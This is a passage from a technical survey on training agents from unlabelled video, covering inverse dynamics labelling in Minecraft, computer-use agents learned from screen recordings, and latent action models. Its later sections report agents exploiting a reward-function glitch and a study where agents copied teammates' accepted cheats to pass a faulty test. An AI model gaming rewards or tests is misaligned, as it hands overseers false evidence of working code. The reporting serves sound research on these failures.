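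For the second property, Morin and colleagues used an open grid of 20 by 20 cells. The expert starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one, so any mixture of moves right and down is equally good. If it chooses between them by tossing a fair coin, even a perfect policy can predict its next move only half the time. Two consecutive positions reveal the move with certainty. In terms of entropy, H, which measures how unpredictable something is,

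H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s)

always holds. Away from the grid's edges, the right-hand side is one bit and the left-hand side is zero. As the expert became more random, cloning from a small number of recorded actions got much worse, while cloning from pseudo-labels hardly changed.

Morin and colleagues also prove that good labels lead to a good policy. Write h for the true inverse model, ĥ for the learned one, and D for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the expert meets. With unlimited video and a flexible enough policy,

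D(expert's policy, policy cloned from the labels) ≤ D(h, ĥ)

So the cloned policy is at least as close to the expert as the labeller is to the truth. The guarantee covers only situations that the expert visits, so a policy that drifts elsewhere after a mistake has the same problem as any other cloned policy.

The same proof applies to a system that predicts the next frame and then infers the action that would produce it. With unlimited video, the two approaches yield the same policy. But real predictions contain errors, and Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues describe the resulting bias as a drawback of predicting the frame first in *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*

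### When the advantage disappears

The benefit of pseudo-labelling depends heavily on the environment. Morin and colleagues tested it on Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games. With the same number of recorded actions, it did far better than ordinary cloning in nine games, but brought modest gains or none in the other seven. On average, the gains were larger in games where the character moves only when the player moves it. They were smaller where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move the character, since the inverse model then has to separate the player's effect from everything else.

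In a variation on the maze, the agent has some probability at each step of staying where it is, regardless of the command. When that happens, the inverse model can only guess the command from the expert's habits, as with the robot in the corner of its grid, and a policy has to solve the same problem. The inverse model keeps an advantage as long as some commands take effect, but in the extreme case where none ever do, the two methods perform identically.

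*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) states the requirement formally: different pairs of state and action must never lead to the same next state. This is stricter than labelling needs. The labeller is given the first state, so the action is ambiguous only if two actions from that state have the same result. Minecraft has harmless examples, such as pressing forward and back together, which leaves the player standing still, as does pressing neither.

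In all their experiments, Morin and colleagues also assume that the unlabelled footage shows the same expert doing the same task as the recordings. OpenAI's web videos did not meet this condition. After seven passes through the videos, the policy became steadily worse at predicting the contractors' actions, although it did not play any worse. OpenAI suggests that the contractors may have played differently from the people in the web videos, or that the videos may have looked different from the contractors' recordings.

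### What the filter let through

OpenAI's filter removed footage with channel logos, pictures of the player's face, console versions of the game or other game modes. OpenAI did not filter for how the player behaved. Rejecting videos described as "multiplayer" probably removed many in which players could cheat or harass one another, but OpenAI did this to match its test environment, where the agent plays alone.

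The policy therefore learned whatever was common in the footage, such as entering villages and taking rare items from the chests. This is ordinary play in Minecraft, but behavioural cloning would have taught it just the same if it had been against the rules. The inverse model would not filter out such behaviour either. Knocking down a neighbour's wall takes the same mouse button as mining stone, so a model trained entirely on honest play can label both actions.

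OpenAI's researchers noted that players can spell out offensive messages in blocks and that the policy could learn to do so, though they expected such footage to be too rare to have much effect. This is a prediction, as is their broader warning about inappropriate behaviour in internet data, because OpenAI did not report an experiment with footage of misconduct.

OpenAI did measure and remove one habit, that of doing nothing. People press no key and leave the mouse still in 35 per cent of frames, but early cloned policies did so much more often, in many cases over 95 per cent of the time. This suggests that cloning can exaggerate a common behaviour as well as copy it. Deleting the idle frames generally improved crafting.

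Deleting every idle frame from the training data did not always stop the idleness. Policies that predicted each key independently still did nothing in many frames. Suppose there are two keys and players always press exactly one of them, each half the time. A policy that decides about each key separately will press neither with probability 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter. OpenAI reduced the problem by having the policy choose most of the keys jointly. Filtering footage by conduct carries a similar risk, because a policy can recombine parts of acceptable actions into one that the filter removed.

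### Faults that the videos did not teach

Two later accounts describe misbehaviour with other causes. The first is in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results co-written by Jeff Clune, who also worked on the 2022 project. If a Minecraft player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The item is useless, but OpenAI's reward function counted it. An agent that began reinforcement learning from the general policy learned to collect rewards this way. The agent that began from the early-game version did not, and the researchers' explanation is that it had a stronger habit of crafting properly. If so, well-chosen demonstrations protected it against a flaw in the reward function.

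The two accounts differ on how far the first agent got. According to Dharna and colleagues, it failed to learn even the prerequisites for a pickaxe. In the 2022 paper, it mined iron ore and made furnaces, and mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe. The two descriptions can hardly both fit the same trained agent, so the trick is better supported than the claim about how much damage it did.

In the second case, Jucys and colleagues found that the finished agent could mistake a villager for a tree. They placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and hemmed him in with invisible blocks. In about 30 per cent of these staged episodes, the agent punched him to death, which takes around 20 blows. In ordinary villages it sometimes attacked villagers standing under trees, but they ran off and it stopped attacking. Jucys and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently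 pursues the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation. Removing violent clips from the training videos would probably not have prevented it, because the agent was punching the villager as it had learned to punch trees.

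## Computer use learned from screen recordings: FDM-1 and VideoAgentTrek

OpenAI's labeller could infer actions in only one game. Far more footage exists of ordinary computer work, because people have posted software tutorials and recordings of film editing and live programming for two decades. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (February 2026) describes FDM-1, a policy trained on such recordings that controls a computer through key presses and mouse movements. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *VideoAgentTrek*, had already used tutorial videos to train an agent that works from screenshots.

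### How FDM-1's labeller works

Screen video suits pseudo-labelling because many actions leave a visible trace. If the letter K appears in a text box, the user almost certainly pressed the K key. Copying is harder to detect, since pressing Cmd+C usually changes nothing on the screen. The evidence appears when the user pastes the text, perhaps minutes later. A labeller for this footage therefore needs much more context than the 6.4 seconds of video that OpenAI's labeller used.

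Standard Intelligence, a San Francisco company, trained its labeller on 40,000 hours of screen recordings with action labels from contractors. This is about 20 times as much as OpenAI used for Minecraft. The labeller is a masked diffusion model, which fills in missing actions over several rounds:

1. The program interleaves the video frames with blanks for the actions.
2. Using all the frames, earlier and later, the model estimates how likely each action is at each blank.
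3. The program fills in the blanks where the model is most confident.
4. The model estimates the remaining actions again, with the new labels as extra evidence, and the cycle repeats until no blanks are left.

Filling in the blanks gradually avoids a problem with choosing each key independently, as some of OpenAI's Minecraft policies did. If the frames fit both "form" and "from", choosing the two middle letters separately could produce "foom". Standard Intelligence found that typing errors were extremely common when it trained the labeller with an ordinary classification loss instead.

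The company has collected 11 million hours of screen recordings, 275 times as much as the contractors labelled, but it trained FDM-1 on only a portion of them. Openly available collections are far smaller. *CUA-Suite* (2026) describes its 55 hours of expert recordings as the largest open video collection for desktop computer use.

FDM-1 itself predicts the next action from earlier frames and actions. Its developers compress the video so that about 1 hour 40 minutes at 30 frames per second fits into a million tokens, the units a model processes. They estimate that existing vision-language models use a million tokens for one minute of video.

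FDM-1 also compresses mouse movements, because on a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels the cursor could move in about 8.3 million different ways between two frames. It splits each movement into a horizontal and a vertical part, measures both relative to the size of the screen, and assigns each to one of 49 bins, which leaves 2,401 combinations. The bins are narrow for small movements and wide for large ones, because a few pixels matter much more when the cursor is near a button than when it is crossing the screen. The policy also predicts where the next click will land, which helps it move the cursor accurately.

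### Better with the mouse, slower at typing

All the results for FDM-1 come from Standard Intelligence's own internal tests. To judge the pseudo-labels, the company trained some policies on contractor data and others on pseudo-labelled video, then ran every saved version 5,000 times on each task. The policies trained on pseudo-labels were better at hitting targets with the mouse, operating interface controls and remembering symbols. They also improved at typing and verbal tasks with training, but more slowly than the policies trained on contractor data. The company attributes the slower improvement to errors introduced by the labeller.

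An inferred action can't be more accurate than a correctly recorded one, so the advantage on mouse tasks presumably comes from having more footage. The contractor data also ran out early, so further training would have repeated the same recordings. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a policy would do if trained on an equally large set of recorded actions.

Standard Intelligence also connected FDM-1 to a car through a web page that accepts arrow keys. After fine-tuning on less than an hour of driving data, the policy steered the car around a block in San Francisco. It began with 50 per cent accuracy at predicting whether the driver would press left, right or nothing. A model with the same video encoder but no pretraining on internet video did significantly worse, which suggests that some of what FDM-1 learned from screen recordings helped it drive. But neither accuracy at predicting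 key presses nor a drive around one block is much evidence that the policy is safe.

### VideoAgentTrek: finding the action, then its details

Lu and colleagues started with searches such as "Excel tutorial". If at least 80 per cent of a sample of videos from a YouTube channel was suitable, they took all the channel's videos. This produced 55,000 videos totalling about 10,000 hours. A cursor detector then picked out the stretches where someone was using the computer, which came to 7,377 hours.

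VideoAgentTrek's inverse dynamics model has two parts. An event detector identifies the type of each action and when it starts and ends, such as a click between 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. A second model uses that segment to predict the action's parameters, which are the coordinates of a click or the text typed. GPT-5 then writes a brief reason for the step, based on the narration and the frames before and after the action. Lu and colleagues obtained 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

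Many of the labels were wrong. The table shows the percentage of actions the detector found in 23 hours of held-out recordings. It also shows how often human reviewers accepted the parameters in a separate sample of 500 predictions from unfamiliar tutorials.

| Action | Found by the detector (%) | Parameters accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 76 | 71 |
| Scroll | 80 | 74 |
| Typing | 64 | 67 |
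| Drag | 52 | 37 |
| Single key or shortcut | 8 | 36 |
| All | 70 | 66 |

If the errors were independent, only about 1.5 per cent of ten-step sequences would have acceptable parameters throughout.

Training on these labels still helped. Lu and colleagues trained a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters on the steps from the videos, then on clean human demonstrations. It completed 15.8 per cent of the 369 desktop tasks in OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3 per cent for a model trained only on the human demonstrations. On AgentNetBench, which scores individual steps, the figures were 69.3 and 64.1 per cent. Training on half the video produced most of the improvement, with 13.3 per cent on OSWorld-Verified and 68.1 per cent on AgentNetBench. The video stage also included a small number of examples of locating items on a screen, so the videos may not account for the whole gain.

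The videos seem to have helped the agent with longer tasks as well. When Lu and colleagues raised the step limit from 20 to 50, its success rate rose from 14.1 to 15.8 per cent. The model without video training stayed at 9.3 per cent.

FDM-1 and VideoAgentTrek differ mainly in what they keep from a recording. FDM-1 keeps the continuous movement, while VideoAgentTrek reduces the recording to screenshots and separate actions. Continuous movement matters for tasks such as shaping an object in the 3D program Blender, and Standard Intelligence criticises VideoAgentTrek for being unable to do such work. VideoAgentTrek's design lets it build on a model that can already follow written instructions, whereas FDM-1 started without a language model. VideoAgentTrek's event detector also needed only 154 hours of recordings with logged actions. The two projects used different tests, so their results don't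 show which design works better.

### Newer labellers

More recent projects have used general-purpose AI models to label the actions. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) started from the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos and narrowed the set to 4.16 million videos, about 300,000 hours in total. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then inferred the actions, producing 12.7 million task recordings. In a manual check of 200 actions, more than 95 per cent had accurate parameters.

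This was about 40 times as much footage as VideoAgentTrek had, with apparently cleaner labels, but success on OSWorld's full desktop tasks rose only from 10.4 to 12.3 per cent. Success on AndroidWorld's phone tasks rose from 23.3 to 31.9 per cent. An agent trained only on the video data completed 6.0 per cent of the phone tasks, so the clean demonstrations that normally followed in training were essential.

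A model can also learn the wrong thing from accurate labels. In the frame just before a click, the cursor is usually on the button already, so a model can learn to click wherever the cursor is. Tutorial makers add further clues by drawing boxes and arrows around the right button. An agent doing a real task has none of these clues. Xie, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *T2T Technical Report*, therefore rejected heavily annotated videos. For each action, they searched backwards for the latest frame that showed the target with the cursor somewhere else. If their checking models couldn't find the target, they discarded the click.

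Xie and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to infer the actions in 16,974 videos, obtaining 937,912 steps. Training on part of this data raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at finding items in professional software from 50.3 to 57.9 per cent. On phone tasks with an instruction for every step, its share of correct steps rose from 72.6 to 80.4 per cent. Neither test required the model to complete a whole task by itself. The trained model recognised none of 54 cases in which the requested item was missing, while the original model had recognised three. Xie and colleagues had left such examples out of the training.

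*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used games to test whether one labeller can cover many programs. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games, and a labeller trained on recordings of this kind then labelled 1,055 hours of YouTube footage. Seeing just a tenth of a second of later footage raised the share of key presses it got right from 39 to 73 per cent. It was less reliable on unfamiliar games. In *Battlefield 6* it got 48 per cent right, compared with 62 per cent for a labeller fine-tuned on that game.

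Choi and colleagues then used the gameplay to pretrain models that control robots. Adding the pseudo-labelled videos raised success in simulated navigation from 75.3 to 83.3 per cent but lowered it in simulated object handling from 96.6 to 92.2 per cent. The researchers think object handling depends more on precise human examples than on variety. FDM-1's slower progress at typing fits this explanation, since one wrong key misspells a word.

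Labelling can also take a lot of computing time. The released version of this labeller takes about six seconds to process one second of video on an H100, a powerful AI chip, according to its page, open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*. At that speed, 11 million hours of video would take about 66 million chip-hours.

Keyboard shortcuts are still a common weakness of these labellers. The one in *Watch and Learn* (2026) doesn't handle them, although most have menu equivalents. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes an open labeller for Mac recordings that performed well on 44 test clips, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 0.86. The paper warns that the model can miss or invent actions that leave no visual evidence. Such errors could matter for safety, because a shortcut may delete a file or send a message.

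### Private data, bad habits and bug-finding

Screen recordings can reveal emails, customer records and account numbers. Pseudo-labelling may make this worse by turning what someone typed in a recording into text. Lu and colleagues list eight criteria for choosing videos, including stable pictures, captions and recent software, but none concerns privacy or the user's conduct. Choi and colleagues chose gameplay partly because it contains little personal information. Private data could enter a training set of screen recordings, but the benchmark results do not measure whether an agent would later reproduce it.

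Unsafe habits could enter in the same way. A clear, well-narrated tutorial might tell viewers to switch off their antivirus program or ignore a security warning. It would pass a filter for picture quality and relevance, and behavioural cloning would treat the step as correct. In VideoAgentTrek, GPT-5 would probably add a plausible reason for the step, and the agent would learn from that too. This is inferred from how the training works, and the gains on ordinary tasks don't show whether it happens. Xiong and colleagues write in their impact statement that they see no societal consequences that need highlighting.

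FDM-1's bug-finding demonstration is more direct evidence of a capability with harmful uses. The policy found a bug in a mock banking app by trying to reach as many different states as possible, which software testers call fuzzing. A bank could use this to find faults before release, but a criminal could also use it to look for faults to exploit. However, the app was only a mock-up, and finding a bug is only one step towards stealing money. Standard Intelligence's test system can also copy a virtual computer in the middle of a task and explore from that point many times, which an outsider could not do with a bank's live servers.

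Standard Intelligence expects its models to become superhuman at general computer tasks. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, it also says that current alignment techniques are not enough to safely steer a model with human-level learning abilities. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that the company planned to develop safety guardrails for computer use. FDM-1 makes this work harder because it acts without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor would have to judge it by its actions.

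### Copying while at work

An agent can also learn from a tutorial without any training. *TutorialGUI* (2026) distinguishes systems that train on tutorials from those that consult them during a task. In the simplest version of the second approach, the agent's parameters stay fixed and a program adds the demonstration to the agent's input before it acts.

In *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an agent that searches YouTube for help with its task. A vision-language model checks the videos, infers the actions and divides them into short segments, each with a stated goal. Before every action, the agent chooses at most one segment to consult.

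Supplying videos raised success from 41.0 to 43.1 per cent on 361 of the OSWorld-Verified tasks. Even without videos, the agent scored far above VideoAgentTrek's 15.8 per cent because it used a stronger model. The search found suitable videos for 211 tasks, and success on those rose from 46.8 to 50.3 per cent, a gain of about seven tasks. The gain depended on careful selection, as success fell to 45.8 per cent, slightly worse than with no video, when Liu and colleagues supplied one long demonstration instead of short segments. On WebArena, a set of simulated websites, videos made to teach the relevant skills raised success from 47.3 to 51.5 per cent.

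A tutorial that shows bad conduct could therefore affect an agent on its next task, without retraining. Removing the video should also be easier than removing a habit from a trained model. Both points are inferences, since Liu and colleagues studied whether tutorials were useful and did not test harmful ones.

The most direct evidence of agents copying misconduct at run time comes from text-based experiments. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The rules forbade writing special code to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or stop and report the fault. Agents in teams could open a text file containing their teammates' code. In most versions of the experiment, a label showed whether the system had accepted that code.

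When working alone, 7 per cent of agents cheated. In teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The difference from working alone came partly from the instructions, because team members were told that the system accepted code if it passed the visible tests. With only this sentence added, 30 of 68 solitary agents cheated. In a later experiment that kept the sentence constant, adding one accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 44 to 96 per cent.

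These figures are for one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. In GPT-5.6 Terra, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 17 to 58 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, and the teammate's code may show them how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. The evidence supports both. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who were then shown them still cheated.

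A warning in the team chat worked much better if it came before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, and 82 per cent did when it was marked as accepted.

Seeing an accepted cheat had less influence once the conversation ended. Among agents given a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 per cent if they had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

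Training on video differs from this in three ways. Vaid's agents read the code itself, so they had no missing actions to infer. The agents behind the 94 per cent figure also saw an explicit sign of approval, which raw video lacks. The agents' parameters never changed, whereas behavioural cloning alters the policy and can affect everything it does afterwards. Vaid leaves open whether accepted cheats would cause lasting misconduct if they entered a training set.

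## Inferring actions with no labels: LAPO and latent action models

OpenAI and Standard Intelligence had to pay people to record thousands of hours of key presses before they could label any video. A latent action model postpones the need for such recordings by learning its own codes for the changes between frames. Code 3, for example, might stand for whatever moves the figure on the screen to the left. A policy then learns to predict the next code, and someone connects the codes to real controls only at the end.

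Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2019), in *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, compare this with watching a friend play a video game before trying it yourself. You learn the goal and the kinds of moves available, but you still have to find out which button does what.

### ILPO: one prediction for every code

Their algorithm, ILPO, starts with a fixed number of codes, usually one for each real action. A network G takes the current state s_t and a code z, and predicts the change that follows, Δ_t = s_{t+1} − s_t. ILPO makes a prediction for every code but corrects only the closest one:

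L_min = min over z: ‖Δ_t − G(s_t, z)‖²

Suppose a figure moves one step left (−1) or right (+1), equally often, and a model makes one prediction of the move for each of two codes. If training corrects only the closer prediction each time, one code can settle on −1 and the other on +1. If training corrected both, each would settle on the average change, 0, even though the figure never stays still.

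A policy over codes, π(z | s_t), learns at the same time how likely each change is. Its loss compares the true change with the average prediction:

L_exp = ‖Δ_t − Σ_z π(z | s_t) G(s_t, z)‖²

The learner then tries real actions, finds the code that best predicts each result, and trains a small network to turn codes into actions. Edwards and colleagues tested ILPO on three classic control problems and a platform game, CoinRun. They report that it matched the expert after a few steps of practice and outperformed Behavioral Cloning from Observation.

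However, an average can hide what the demonstrator did. In the left-or-right example, if a third code stood for keeping still, a policy that never moved would give the same loss, because its average change is also 0. ILPO can also get stuck using only a few codes, since a code that is never the closest doesn't improve. *Learning to Act Without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) found that ILPO's policy collapsed in several Procgen games, where the levels vary much more than in the original tests.

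### LAPO's three stages

Schmidt and Jiang's own method, LAPO, doesn't try every code. An encoder looks at both frames and works out a code for the change that actually occurred. A decoder, which is a small world model, then has to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code:

z_t = encoder(o_t, o_{t+1})

ô_{t+1} = decoder(o_t, z_t)

L = ‖ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖²

Training adjusts both networks together to reduce L. In practice, each network also receives one earlier frame.

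The loss would be zero if the encoder copied the whole next frame into z_t and the decoder copied it out. LAPO therefore uses an information bottleneck to limit how much z_t can carry, replacing the encoder's output with the nearest entry in a codebook of allowed codes. The decoder already has o_t, so the limited space is best used for what has changed since o_t. In a simple game, that is mostly the result of the player's action.

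In the second stage, the encoder assigns a code to every transition in the video, and a policy learns to predict the code from the current frame alone. This is behavioural cloning with codes in place of actions:

L = ‖π(o_t) − z_t‖²

The third stage adds a translator, a small network that turns codes into real commands. The translator can learn from a few labelled transitions. If the learner can act in the environment, its own actions provide the labels, and reinforcement learning can further improve the policy and translator.

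### An example with four moves

In the earlier grid example, we assume the robot is away from the walls and moves up, down, left and right equally often. To simplify the arithmetic, we represent each frame by the robot's position alone, so the loss is the squared distance between the predicted and true positions.

With only one code, the decoder can't distinguish the moves. Its best prediction is the average of the four new positions, which is the cell the robot has just left, so the loss is 1. With two codes, the best arrangement groups up with right and down with left. For up and right, the decoder predicts a point half a cell up and half a cell to the right, so the loss is 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. With three codes, two moves each get their own code and the other two share one, which lowers the average loss to 0.25. With four codes, every move can have its own and the loss is zero.

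Training therefore favours one code per direction, even though the training data has no direction labels. The codes can be matched to the directions in 24 equally good ways, and which one the model learns is arbitrary. If each code stands for the same direction everywhere on the grid, three labelled moves in different directions are enough to identify the match, because the fourth follows by elimination.

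### How well LAPO worked

Schmidt and Jiang trained a separate model for each of the 16 Procgen games, using about 8 million frames from an expert policy. After 4 million frames of practice, LAPO matched the expert on average and exceeded it in nine games. A policy trained from scratch for the same number of frames reached 44 per cent of the expert's score. The expert had trained for much longer, but the paper gives two figures for this, 25 million and 50 million frames.

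Without practice, fewer than 256 labelled transitions were enough for LAPO to match the policy that had practised from scratch.

Plots of the codes showed clusters that matched the true actions in games such as Maze and Miner. The codes were more fragmented in games such as CoinRun, which show only the part of the level around the character. New scenery appears as the character moves, so the code has to represent the scenery as well as the move.

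The footage was also unusually convenient because it showed an expert playing the same game with the same controls. Schmidt and Jiang warn that a lot of randomness can degrade the codes. They also point out that LAPO learns an action's visible effect, so a delayed effect means a delayed code. Pressing Cmd+C has little visible effect, so a code would capture little about it.

### Genie and LAPA

Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, names Genie (2024) as one of two systems that took the idea further. Genie applied it on a larger scale to generate interactive environments. The decoder matters more than the policy in such a system, because a user can choose a code and see the frame the decoder generates from it. The codes serve as game controls even though nobody recorded the original controls. A robot could use a similar world model to plan, by comparing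 the frames that different codes would produce.

LAPA (2025) applied latent actions to robots and added written instructions. A large model first learns to predict the latent action codes, then trains on real robot actions. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version pretrained only on videos of people handling objects outperformed OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model pretrained on robot demonstrations with recorded actions. This result is striking given the embodiment gap between people and robots.

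A later test was less encouraging. *ELA* (Hsu and Stone, 2026) trained a new policy on codes from LAPA's released encoder, which had been trained on more than a million recordings. The training data for each of five kitchen tasks were 10 robot demonstrations and 40 human videos. The policy succeeded in 26 per cent of trials, compared with 48 per cent for an ordinary policy trained only on the robot demonstrations. This shows that the codes were a poor basis for learning from a few examples, but not that LAPA as a whole fails, because the test kept the encoder fixed and did not use LAPA's large pretrained policy.

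### When a code keeps its meaning

In the grid example, the loss does not require a code to mean the same thing in every cell. The decoder knows where the robot is, so code 1 could mean left in one cell and right in the next, and the loss would still be zero. A translator that receives only the code could not then choose the right command. Schmidt and Jiang think a milder form of this problem explains why LAPO levelled off at a lower score when it learned only from labels than when it could practise.

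Lachapelle worked out conditions under which the problem can't occur. A good set of codes should have three properties:

- The same action in the same state always gets the same code.
- An action has the same code in every state.
- Different actions never share a code.

If all three hold, the translator only has to learn a fixed list of which code stands for which action. Lachapelle proves that they do hold for the best solution of a slightly modified LAPO loss:

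E[‖o_{t+1} − decoder(o_t, z)‖² + β H(z | o_t, o_{t+1})]

Here the encoder gives each code a probability. H is the entropy of those probabilities and is zero when one code has probability 1. The constant β sets how heavily the loss penalises this entropy.

The proof requires at least as many codes as actions, and each action's effect must vary smoothly with the scene. No two actions can have the same effect in the same state, which rules out the robot in the corner of its grid. The states in which the demonstrator uses an action must also form one connected region. If a player jumps only at two separate places in a level, jumping could have a different code at each. Finally, the regions for any two actions must overlap. If a driver turns left only in one town and right only in another, one code could represent both turns, because the decoder can tell the towns apart.

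This gives one reason why discrete codes, such as the entries in a codebook, do well. Suppose a robot arm can be anywhere along a table, and "left" has code 1 at one end and code 2 at the other. The encoder's probability for code 1 would have to fall from 1 to 0 between the two ends. Because the encoder's output varies smoothly, it would pass through values such as 0.5, which the entropy term penalises. A continuous code could change gradually along the table without this penalty, until the same number meant something else at the far end.

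The theory also shows that a perfectly consistent demonstrator is a problem. If the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state, the decoder can predict the next frame without any code, so the encoder can give every action the same code. Edwards and colleagues likewise needed some noise in their demonstrations.

Lachapelle's result assumes unlimited data and a world in which the current frame and the action determine the next frame. The result is also for the modified loss. Lachapelle suspects that LAPO's original encoder, which picks a single codebook entry without giving probabilities, could still switch meanings abruptly.

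### What moving backgrounds do to the codes

The assumption that the action explains every change fails in real footage, where people walk past, the camera shakes and the light changes. Suppose a moving background accounts for 90 per cent of the squared difference between two frames and the robot for 10 per cent. A code that describes only the background can remove up to 90 per cent of the loss, compared with 10 per cent for one that describes only the robot. If the code has room for just one of them, training will favour the background.

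Nikulin and colleagues tested this with four simulated bodies, including a cheetah and a humanoid. They recorded 5,000 demonstrations for each, then added moving background videos, camera shake and changes in the body's colour as distractors. LAPO performed worse than a policy cloned directly from the few available action labels.

Several changes to LAPO helped to preserve information about the actions. The most important were comparing frames up to ten steps apart and enlarging the code from 128 numbers to 8,192. The modified model also predicted a compressed description of the next frame instead of its pixels. The researchers measured the effect with a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the true actions from the codes. The probe's error fell by a factor of eight, but the resulting policies scored at most twice as high as LAPO's, only slightly better than direct cloning. The larger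 codes also contained a great deal of information about the background, which the policy had to learn to predict along with the actions.

A few true labels helped much more. The translator needs some labels anyway, so Nikulin and colleagues also used them to train the encoder, requiring its codes to predict the true action wherever one was available. With labels for about 2.5 per cent of the data, the policy reached 44 per cent of the score of a policy cloned from all the true actions. The labels also made smaller codes practical. Cutting the code to 64 numbers reduced performance by 16 per cent with labels and by 63 per cent without them.

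These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the models' settings with access to the true actions. The method also failed to beat direct cloning when the video showed three of the bodies and the policy had to control the fourth. This matters for robots that learn from people, because a robot's body and a person's differ even more.

### Masking out the background

Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, tried to repair the codes without using action labels in the first stage. Their method, MaskLAM, uses an existing image-segmentation model, SAM 2.1, to mark the pixels that belong to the robot or simulated body. Someone draws a box around the body in the first frame, and the model follows it from there. The decoder's errors then count only inside this mask, M:

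L = ‖M ⊙ (ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1})‖² / (number of pixels in M)

The operator ⊙ multiplies each pixel's error by 1 inside the mask and by 0 outside it. The encoder still receives the whole image, because objects around the body may help explain its movement, but encoding the background no longer reduces the loss.

The table gives results for the Control Suite, which has the same kinds of distractor as the previous experiment, and for Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects in front of moving backgrounds. Figures are percentages of the expert's score or success rate.

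| Method | Control Suite, clean | Control Suite, distractors | Meta-World, clean | Meta-World, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 24 | 8 | 85 | 64 |
| LAPO-Slots, which separates the scene into objects | 13 | 5 | 83 | 83 |
| Training the encoder with true labels | 61 | 57 | 73 | 78 |
| MaskLAM with SAM 2.1 masks | 49 | 36 | 83 | 83 |
| MaskLAM with perfect masks | 51 | 38 | 83 | 84 |

Masking removed most of the damage on Meta-World, even when the masks were imperfect. On the Control Suite, masking more than quadrupled LAPO's score but left it well below the score reached with true labels. A linear probe recovered the actions about equally well from both sets of codes, so missing information doesn't explain this gap. Fechner and colleagues suggest that codes trained with labels are more reliable when the policy drifts into unfamiliar situations, which is more likely in the Control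 Suite's longer runs.

A drawback of the masks is that someone has to decide what counts as the body. For example, a mask around a person riding an electric scooter would leave out the scooter. All the distractors were artificial, so performance on ordinary web video remains untested.

### Comparing 41 designs

By 2026 LAPO had many variants, but their developers had tested them in different ways. In August 2026, Bu, Hu and colleagues compared 41 designs under the same conditions in *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning*. For each design, they trained a latent action model on video and used its codes to train a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They then trained the vision-language model on robot actions.

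They tested the policies on three simulated benchmarks. LIBERO has tasks for one arm, and RoboTwin2.0 has tasks for two. LIBERO-Plus repeats the LIBERO tasks with the robot starting in different positions, which appeared in the video but not in the robot demonstrations.

The original LAPO method had the highest average success rate, at 73.3 per cent. Codes made by compressing the difference between two frames' features from the image model DINOv2 reached 72.8 per cent. Codes based on optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved, had the lowest rate, at about 64 per cent, and adding optical flow to LAPO made it worse. Bu and colleagues suggest that optical flow misses changes such as contact and deformation, and that errors in estimating the motion carry over into the codes.

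The strength of the bottleneck mattered more than its type. The table gives success rates in per cent for the best setting of each type, with codes of 64 numbers.

| Bottleneck | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | RoboTwin2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra restriction | 91.3 | 44.5 | 85.2 |
| Codebook | 91.0 | 51.7 | 82.1 |
| Codes kept close to a normal distribution (VAE) | 91.0 | 43.3 | 85.9 |
| Few active numbers in each code | 91.5 | 46.8 | 83.1 |
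| Random projections kept close to normal (SIGReg) | 90.8 | 46.7 | 84.1 |

The codebook worked best when the robot's starting position changed and worst on the two-arm tasks. Bu and colleagues think discrete codes may capture reusable movements but lose some of the fine detail that two arms need. This helps reconcile earlier findings. Schmidt and Jiang found their codebook important in games with a few separate commands. Nikulin and colleagues worked with simulated bodies that used continuous joint commands, and they got much better codes on clean footage after removing the codebook.

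Codes of 32 numbers gave the best balance overall. Shortening them to eight numbers raised the LIBERO-Plus result from 51.6 to 52.6 per cent but reduced success on the two-arm tasks from 85.6 to 80.2 per cent. Rescaling the codes to a standard range before the second stage usually made the policy slightly worse.

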